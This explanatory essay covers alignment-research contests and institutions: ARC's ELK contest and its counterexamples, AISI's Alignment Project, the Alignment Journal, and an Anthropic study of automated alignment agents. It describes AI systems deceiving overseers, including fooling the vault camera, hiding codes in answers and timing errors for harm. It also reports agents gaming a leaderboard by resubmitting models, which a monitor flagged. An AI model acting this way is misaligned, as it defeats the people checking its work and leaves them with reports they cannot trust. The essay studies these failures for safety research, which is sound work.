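In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible series of actions. It has learned from people which videos look good to them, and it carries out the actions that it predicts will lead to such a video.

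Some actions would make the video look good without protecting the diamond. The system might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that fools them too.

To predict the video correctly, however, the system must in some sense have computed that the diamond would be gone. ARC wanted to extract this information with a "reporter", an added part that reads the system's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. It is hard to train a reporter that answers based on what the system has computed rather than giving the answer a person would give after watching the video.

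### One proposal from start to finish

ARC tested ideas through a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a possible world in which it fails. The simplest proposal goes like this:

1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers correctly about these will also answer honestly about hard scenes.
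2. The breaker describes a test case in which the system and its owner picture the world differently. The owner thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the system keeps a record of what is at every point in space.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get. It searches the record for the diamond and converts its position into the owner's terms. ARC calls this the direct translator.
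4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. It takes only the actions and the video and works out what a person would conclude from them. ARC calls this the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If this fails, the builder needs a new method.

Three scenes show why the builder loses this round:

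| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include scenes like the first two, where people know the right answer, but not scenes like the third, where they would get it wrong. Both reporters therefore earn the same score in training, and the builder has no argument that training would favour the honest one. If the people who label the scenes make any mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

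The builder's next idea is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator finds weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer will now get the scene wrong, so training will penalize it.

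The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a better observer who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test a human operator can set, but it will still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors no human knows. Christiano and colleagues continued in this way through three methods of improving the data and five of penalising bad reporters. They had a counterexample to each, though they called their case against the last one "very far from watertight".

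To win, the breaker has to show that the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. ARC had no formal definition of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues thought they could manage without one as long as every proposal failed in obvious cases, such as a system that swaps the diamond for a fake and reports that the diamond is safe. They would count it as progress if people ever had to argue about whether the system "really knew". Another writer on the AI Alignment Forum later doubted that ARC could postpone defining knowledge, because it is hard to distinguish what a system believes from what it merely represents.

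### 197 proposals

The rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* let entrants win a prize without solving the problem. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had published, so that only a new one could defeat it. A sufficiently promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. Entrants could email a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to handle.

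The essay *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a search for researchers ARC might hire, and the rules list helping people understand the problem as a major purpose. The prize money is therefore a poor measure of progress on ELK.

Newcomers could take part. Holden Karnofsky, a board member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had read Nielsen's online guide to neural networks but never a textbook on them. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his proposals would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. In that round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000.

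The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gave counterexamples to each family. The table covers the main families, and its last column counts the people or teams ARC listed as winners.

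| Proposal | How it can fail | Winners listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening in the world | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video | Honourable mentions only |
| Penalise a reporter if its workings help to predict what people believe | The reporter simulates a human but scrambles its workings so that nothing else can use them | Honourable mentions only |
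| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers | 16 |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | A small change in the system's internal record can stand for a large change in the world | 1 |
| Penalise a reporter for reading too much of the system's calculations | What people will believe can become clear sooner than what is true | 6 |
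| Compress the system's knowledge before the reporter sees it | The compressed version keeps what a person would believe and drops the rest | 2 |
| Alter the system's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers make sense | A small hidden signal tells the reporter which false story to tell | 1 |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger systems | A stronger system starts to predict in an entirely new way, and simulating a human is the easier way to cover it | 3 |
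| Have the system pass part of its work to a model of human reasoning | The system gives that model a false scene that tricks it into doing useful calculations | None |

The fourth idea is to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the situation has barely changed. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, is the only winner listed for it. Suppose a thief raises a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second, which is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. The penalty should therefore favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

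The breaker replies that the system might store what it knows in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the record but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump as well, and the penalty could favour the wrong reporter.

### Who decides what is possible

The contest gave strangers a common problem statement and a test for judging contributions, which are two of the three parts of success criteria. Some evidence suggests that people other than the judges could apply the test. Rohin Shah, for example, proposed having the system predict what imaginary extra sensors would show, and supplied his own counterexample. This took him about an hour, after perhaps five hours with the report. Another entrant independently proposed much the same thing.

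The contest had no final test. ARC hoped to end up with either a method that seemed to work on paper, and so was ready for experiments, or a case that defeated every method anyone could think of. Neither would be a proof. A method might survive only because the breaker failed to think of the right counterexample, and a case that defeats every known method may not defeat the next one.

Even a rejection is less definite than in mathematics, where anyone can check a counterexample such as the picture frame that refuted Euler's conjecture. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) game, a counterexample describes a possible world, and someone has to judge whether that world really is possible. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues against the imaginary sensors by suggesting that the system might secretly build tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes. If a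 person broke an egg to check, the machines would imitate the sound and produce a yolk. A prize winner who had been on LessWrong for about a month posted a rebuttal of ARC's case against the sensors in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

Before ARC published the counterexample, it had said that it was claiming only that such failures could happen, and that the builder must show that they cannot. Christiano and colleagues also held that a breaker must be able to make any counterexample more precise on request, much as a mathematician can fill in the steps of an informal proof. This lets the builder challenge the judges' assumptions, but the judges still rule on the challenge.

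Those rulings determined the size of the awards for proposals in which the reporter's answers had to be useful to another AI. A reporter can pass secret information through its choice of words. ARC thought this was practically always possible, so proposals that failed this way got an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Better proposals restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. To defeat them, the reporter had to hide its code in facts that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes of at least $5,000.

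The Alignment Research Center admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It had no time to correct mistakes.

One entrant got a ruling reopened in the comments. They had proposed reversing the usual training, so that a program learns to generate the system's internal state from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, one would pick the answer that makes the system's actual state most likely. An organiser replied with a counterexample to a different version, then realised he had been looking at another of the entrant's submissions. After several exchanges, he agreed that the idea looked more promising than the proposals that hidden codes could defeat. He sketched a new counterexample, but conceded that he had not yet described it formally. Both understood the game, yet they needed a long conversation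 to establish what the proposal was. ARC could hardly do that for all 197 proposals.

### Worst cases and useful ideas

The game can also reject methods that would work well in practice, because one possible failure is enough. A commenter made this point about the reporter that scrambles its workings. ARC had cited a cryptographic technique that would make a program's workings unreadable, but the commenter quoted an estimate that applying one version of it to a circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. The organiser answered that in the worst case simulating a human could be easier than honest translation by any margin, so a fixed amount of extra work for scrambling would not matter. The commenter accepted that this met the contest's standard but still expected people to be able to read such a reporter in practice.

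Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, wrote after the contest that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. Another commenter called this a mistake that ruled out the most promising approaches. They argued that data alone can never single out one reporter, so a solution has to exploit the structure of particular systems, which a method that must work for every conceivable system cannot do.

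Christiano and colleagues explained in the report that they feared a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI systems outsmart people, with too little time to find another. They could also try many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Even if no method passed, they expected to learn where the best ones might fail and what to watch for. They did not claim that a rejected idea was useless, and the results post warned that not winning a prize was weak evidence about a proposal's value.

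The worst-case rule also made the contest much easier to run, because entrants only had to agree on what was conceivable. If they had needed to show that their methods would probably work, they would have had to agree on how likely each kind of AI system was, which Soares and Shah could not do. Wikipedia's editors similarly ask whether a source supports a claim and leave open whether the claim is true. In both cases people can settle the easier question together, but someone choosing a method for a real system still needs to know which methods would probably work.

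### Whether entrants built on one another

During the contest, entrants sent their proposals to ARC in private documents, and most could not see what others had tried. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more similar to each other than it had expected. Of the 29 winning entries ARC listed, 16 belonged to a single family of proposals. This suggests that entrants had understood the same problem, but also that many of them spent hours rediscovering one another's ideas. The MATLAB contests avoided this duplication by letting competitors copy the leading program.

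The work that accumulated was mostly posted counterexamples. Before the contest ended, ARC had given $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people for earlier proposals, and later entrants had to overcome the objections to those proposals. Entrants could therefore build on other people's failed proposals, but seldom on partly successful ones. In the comments under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one participant looked forward to publication so that everyone could "continue to build on each others' ideas in the open".

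ARC did not publish all the submissions, but it encouraged entrants to post their own, and people could build on the summaries. One reader proposed a variation on the series of gradually stronger systems, in which each system's state is translated into the terms of the slightly weaker one before it. The reader noticed a weakness in this and suggested fixing it with another entrant's idea. Someone else addressed the problem of hidden codes by suggesting that several systems be trained separately and pass notes to each other, since each would probably invent a different code, but suspected that the systems would eventually settle on a shared one. These steps were small, but the participants assumed that everyone knew the earlier proposals and how they failed, a stage that LessWrong's thread on moral parliaments never reached.

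### The problem after the contest

In the report, Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. After the contest, Xu put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. He thought nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick without revealing any basic obstacle. A later comment on LessWrong estimated that the contest had taken hundreds of hours of people's time. The commenter knew of no entry that anyone had considered both new and extremely promising.

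The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved towards mathematics. It released a paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and described formalizing this practice as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Discussion continued on the forums, where the posts listed under *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* include David Matolcsi's May 2025 critique of part of ARC's agenda.

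Other researchers studied the problem through experiments. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* introduces a project that starts from ARC's report and looks for ways to recover what trained models know. In August 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still used the direct translator and the human simulator to explain its aim. It trains a language model under several standards of oversight, from weak to strong, so that people using it can ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want.

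Some contest entrants had proposed a very similar method. They would have labelled each training example by how careful its evaluator was, then asked the model for the judgement of a far more careful evaluator. ARC objected that no such evaluator appears in the training data, so the model might treat the unfamiliar label as an accident and behave badly. That possibility was enough for ARC to reject the idea in 2022. Researchers can still measure how often the method helps an existing model, which was not part of the contest.

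It was also still unclear whether ELK can be solved at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* appeared in June 2026. A valid proof of impossibility would rule out any method under its own definitions. However, it would need a formal definition of what it means for a system to know something, and researchers who accepted every step could still dispute whether that was the kind of knowledge ARC had in mind.

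## Platforms, a journal and scored tasks for alignment

ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge worked because a few people at one organisation had time to judge 197 proposals about a single question. Four other projects have tried to give alignment researchers shared problems or a shared way to judge work. AI Safety Ideas (2022) was a public website for listing and testing research ideas. The Alignment Project, run by a British government institute, poses problems to established disciplines and funds work on them. The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, relies on peer review. In a study from August 2026, AI agents tried to fix ten specified failures and programs scored the results.

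| Project | Which success criteria it fixes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Ideas | Many separate problem statements, with a contribution test planned for each | Users, moderators and whoever offers a bounty |
| Alignment Project | Problem statements | The institute decides whom to fund |
| Alignment Journal | A contribution test for finished papers | Reviewers and editors |
| Automated researchers | All three, for one narrow failure at a time | Programs that score the result |

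### A public list of research ideas

The makers of AI Safety Ideas wanted people to be able to start alignment research without taking a course or spending three months in London or Berkeley. Anyone could browse the site's projects, some of which came from posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and add new ones. The makers also hoped to help people choose a problem, since newcomers had little to guide them besides the number of votes on forum posts.

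They opened an early version to the public in 2022 and published a plan for the next six months. Users would attach hypotheses to an idea and add results for or against each one. Funders could offer bounties for particular results, and moderators would decide which results to accept. Each reviewed result would get a permanent identifier so that people could cite it like a paper.

This would have given every hypothesis its own contribution test. That works for a claim such as "larger language models flatter their users more", which someone can check in a few weekends and report even if it turns out to be false. Soares's sharp left turn is a much worse fit, because users would have little to upload before the turn happened.

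The makers worried that few people would come, and that those who did would work on other people's agendas instead of forming their own view of what matters. They also feared that agendas aimed mainly at making AI more capable would take up the bounties and mislead new researchers, and that users who didn't understand the dangers would discover ideas that helped make AI more capable. To guard against some of this, they planned to give no agenda special attention. They also planned to choose moderators partly by their scores on the AI Alignment Forum, which would have left the hardest judgements to people the forum already trusted.

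One newcomer thought the listed ideas were surprisingly uniform for a field whose own members called it pre-paradigmatic. Most were based on the familiar view that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous only once it is about as general as human intelligence. The newcomer feared that the site would discourage ideas that didn't fit this view. One of the makers agreed that the site was biased towards existing views and hoped to broaden it later. Another reader gave the title of a listed idea to the language model GPT-3 and posted its output as a way of automating the research.

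It is unclear how many of the planned features the makers built. They intended to study what the platform produced, but no such study seems to have appeared. Apart Research, the group behind the site, became better known for short research hackathons. The site's fate is therefore weak evidence about whether its planned tests would have worked, because a platform can fail for lack of visitors, as the Qwiki did, before anyone tries its tests.

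### Problems for complexity theorists and psychologists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the project would fund research into alignment, control and interpretability. The two broad challenges in AISI's *Our priority research areas* are to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. Researchers who disagree as Soares and Shah do could each find something to apply for.

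AISI divided these challenges into problems for particular disciplines, and The Alignment Project deliberately favoured areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A complexity theorist already knows what counts as a proof, and a psychologist knows how to run a controlled experiment. If AISI can restate part of alignment in their terms, they can apply their own fields' tests to it.

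UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* seeks guarantees for scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. A useful theorem would show that, under stated conditions, neither debater can do better than by arguing honestly. Somebody has to choose those conditions, including how much each debater can compute and what mistakes the judge makes. Other theorists can then check the proof.

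A theorem may be valid without addressing the concern that prompted it. Suppose researchers prove that a system gives the right answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Over a million decisions, it could still be wrong about a thousand times. UK AISI explains that standard learning theory treats such failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might control when they happen and save its errors for the decisions where they do the most harm. The institute wants theorists to address this problem too, but the example shows why researchers need to choose the right thing to prove.

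The second example is looser. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* notes that developers train AI systems on human judgements, which suffer from limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. It seeks ways of collecting judgements that reduce these errors. Experimenters can test such methods where the right answer is known, for instance by measuring whether a checklist helps people spot mistakes in a calculation. For moral blind spots, researchers would first have to agree on what the judges had failed to see, and the dispute about the drinking age began with roughly the same problem.

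UK AISI said it had worked out its questions in most detail for scalable oversight and debate, and that it would also consider problems not on its list. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, according to the application guidance in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute then decides whether to fund the proposal and normally pays monthly, after reports on agreed milestones. These checks help show whether a project is doing what it promised, but they cannot show whether the problem was the right one.

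The institute later closed applications and expected to reopen them in summer 2026. Even a long list of grants would be weak evidence of success, because a grant shows only that the funder found an attempt promising. Better evidence would be a theorem or experiment that alignment researchers outside the project used in their own work.

### A journal for arguments that nobody can prove

The Alignment Journal lets authors choose the problem and has reviewers assess their work. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, regard reviewers' attention as the scarce resource. They think reviewers have too little incentive to do the work, and that some kinds of alignment research lack a suitable pool of reviewers. Most forum posts receive no expert review, though a few popular ones are scrutinized closely. Machine learning conferences review every submission, but hurriedly, and tend to reward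 better performance over better understanding. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature.

The Alignment Journal therefore plans to pay reviewers. Under a pay scale it suggested as a starting point, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early, and an excellent review would earn $1,200 if it arrived two weeks early. Reviewers would stay anonymous during the review, but the journal would normally publish their names if it accepted the paper.

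Peer review usually involves a long discussion that stays private, and only a one-word decision becomes public. To preserve more of that discussion, one reviewer of each accepted paper will write a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, for an extra $300. The abstract will cover the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions, and which readers are likely to find the paper useful. Authors do not have to agree with the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept it.

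The organisers tried this with papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and reported very little conflict between authors and reviewers. Daniel Herrmann wrote one abstract, about a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory. People often compare theories of rational choice by applying them to imagined problems, but a problem can be rigged. If it pays $1,000 to anyone who considers their options in alphabetical order, a sensible theory may score badly for reasons unrelated to the choices it recommends.

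Demski proposed formal conditions for a fair problem. He also studied updateless decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to follow the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. He proved that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow this plan never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that Demski had built the framework for this one theory, which makes it less useful for comparing rival theories. He added that agreeing on what makes a problem fair might help the field evaluate decision theories, because many existing methods assume an answer to the question in dispute.

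Demski proposed part of a final test for decision theories, and no reviewer could make the field adopt it. But Herrmann's abstract lets a sceptic see which assumptions to question before working through a dense paper. The abstract is more useful than a vote count, even if the reviewer and the sceptic disagree about decision theory.

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal named eight senior editors, who decide its policy by consensus. Christiano joined a separate advisory board, which does not normally make editorial decisions. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular AI model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". A paper must be correct and advance understanding. It must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, so the journal can publish work from rival approaches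 without choosing between them.

The correctness requirement will be harder to apply. The journal expects arguments to be sound, which in logic means that the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. Reviewers might agree about what would follow from a sharp left turn and still disagree about whether to expect one. If they applied the rule strictly, the verdict would depend on who reviewed the paper. The editors also require authors to present serious objections prominently, which suggests a more workable standard. A reviewer could accept a well-argued paper whose main premise they doubt, as long as the paper states that doubt prominently.

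### Objections to the journal

When the Alignment Journal was announced on LessWrong, one commenter asked whether it would publish very speculative philosophy. The commenter thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical but admitted that such work would be especially hard for reviewers to judge. The journal's team replied that they had discussed this big question a lot, and asked for a list of papers that could serve as models. The request makes sense if Kuhn was right that researchers learn their standards from past achievements. The commenter suggested a paper by Yudkowsky on decision theory, along with some of their own work, which they described as too unclear for a journal.

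The scope that the journal published in September includes moral philosophy, but editors will reject without review any position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Soares's post about other people's research plans might be rejected under that rule, even though some of the field's best-known researchers responded to it by arguing about what the problem is. Such arguments will probably stay on the forums.

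Somebody else thought the word "alignment" too narrow, since much theoretical work on AI safety does not concern matching a system's values to human ones. The founders had already called the label contested in their announcement and left its eventual meaning to the editorial board. Editors who decide what belongs in a leading journal also influence what ambitious researchers study. The founders acknowledged the related danger that the journal could become a bottleneck where people chase status.

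Another commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make their own kind of research more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit, though he would consider personal donations from companies' current or former employees. A reader proposed keeping out worthless submissions by requiring authors to put down a deposit large enough to cover the cost of a rejection. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and, as far as he knew, had coped by having editors reject poor papers before review.

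The journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers in September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It has no record of decisions to judge yet. The founders intend to publish figures on speed, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. They could also find out whether the journal has created a contribution test by sending some papers to two separate groups of reviewers and checking how often the verdicts match.

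### AI agents and ten measurable failures

A task needs no reviewers once somebody has chosen how to score it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included sycophancy, defined as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and deception, defined as stating under pressure what the model knows to be false. The study came from Anthropic, whose Claude models powered the agents.

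Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A program checked its code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. Every score went on a public leaderboard with the code, so the other agents could copy and improve the method, as competitors did in the MathWorks contest.

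The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. If the untrained model scores 60 out of 100 and the trained one scores 80, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. For two benchmarks, that means multiplying the results and taking the square root. A method that closes 80 per cent of one gap and 20 per cent of the other scores 40 per cent, below the simple average of 50, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

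According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and also mostly appeared in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations.

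The agents seem to have benefited from open collaboration. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading one another's results in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each condition had one run, so the result is only suggestive. The agents also converged on familiar ideas, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Nielsen had expected a shared score to have this effect on people.

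### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the study's team then implemented and scored the 30 ideas they produced. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

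Anthropic's example of the difference is deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best methods they found. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage, so the human baseline for those three was very low.

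The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their scores and try again. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. Stronger human researchers with more time might also have done better. The study therefore shows how useful a quick, easily obtained score is to anyone who can check it repeatedly, but not that the agents had better ideas.

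In a separate comparison, the researchers started 30 runs of the agents from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups could read the same literature, much of it presumably written by people with similar expertise, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless to the agents.

A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers did not report any of these methods as best, but they warned that an agent more determined to win might manipulate the scoring.

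### What the score leaves out

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrasted these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, and named eliciting latent knowledge as one. A benchmark for deception needs some way to find out what a model believes, for instance by asking the same question without any pressure to lie. In ARC's vault example, the human simulator would answer that the diamond was safe with or without that pressure, because a person watching the video would think so. Such a benchmark would therefore count its answers as honest.

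The results would not settle the argument between Soares and Shah either. Shah could reasonably count a drop in sycophancy as progress, since he expects alignment to depend on catching bad behaviour during training. Soares doubts only that such gains would survive the sharp left turn, so success with a model 4.7 times larger is compatible with his view. The researchers also used methods found by Claude Sonnet 5 to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This test is closer to the case that worries Soares, but Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 had similar abilities, and neither had been through anything like a sharp left turn.

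The agents' improvements on a single benchmark did not generalise to other tests, a result that bears on a conceptual dispute. Armstrong had used his labelled faces to make much the same point, that a program can succeed in training by learning the wrong rule. Working on several benchmarks together gave better results. This is useful evidence about how to reduce the problem in small models, but it doesn't show that the rule learned this way is the right one.

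Choosing the benchmarks still takes human judgement. Anthropic's blog post on the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claims that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper says more carefully that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, but fallible people chose those benchmarks. In an earlier study of automated alignment research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

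That work can go wrong without anybody noticing. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* found in three case studies that scores often missed the spirit of the alignment task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents work on tasks without clear tests, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A commenter on that paper compared this to aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot followed its specification exactly. Checking the autopilot further against its specification would not have revealed that the specification was wrong.

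Chen and colleagues accept that agents have nothing to work on if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. Conceptual researchers could help by describing failures precisely enough to recognise an example, as ARC did with its diamond. The tool would have no real examples of a failure that Soares expects to appear only after the turn, so people would have to agree that an artificial example was close enough.
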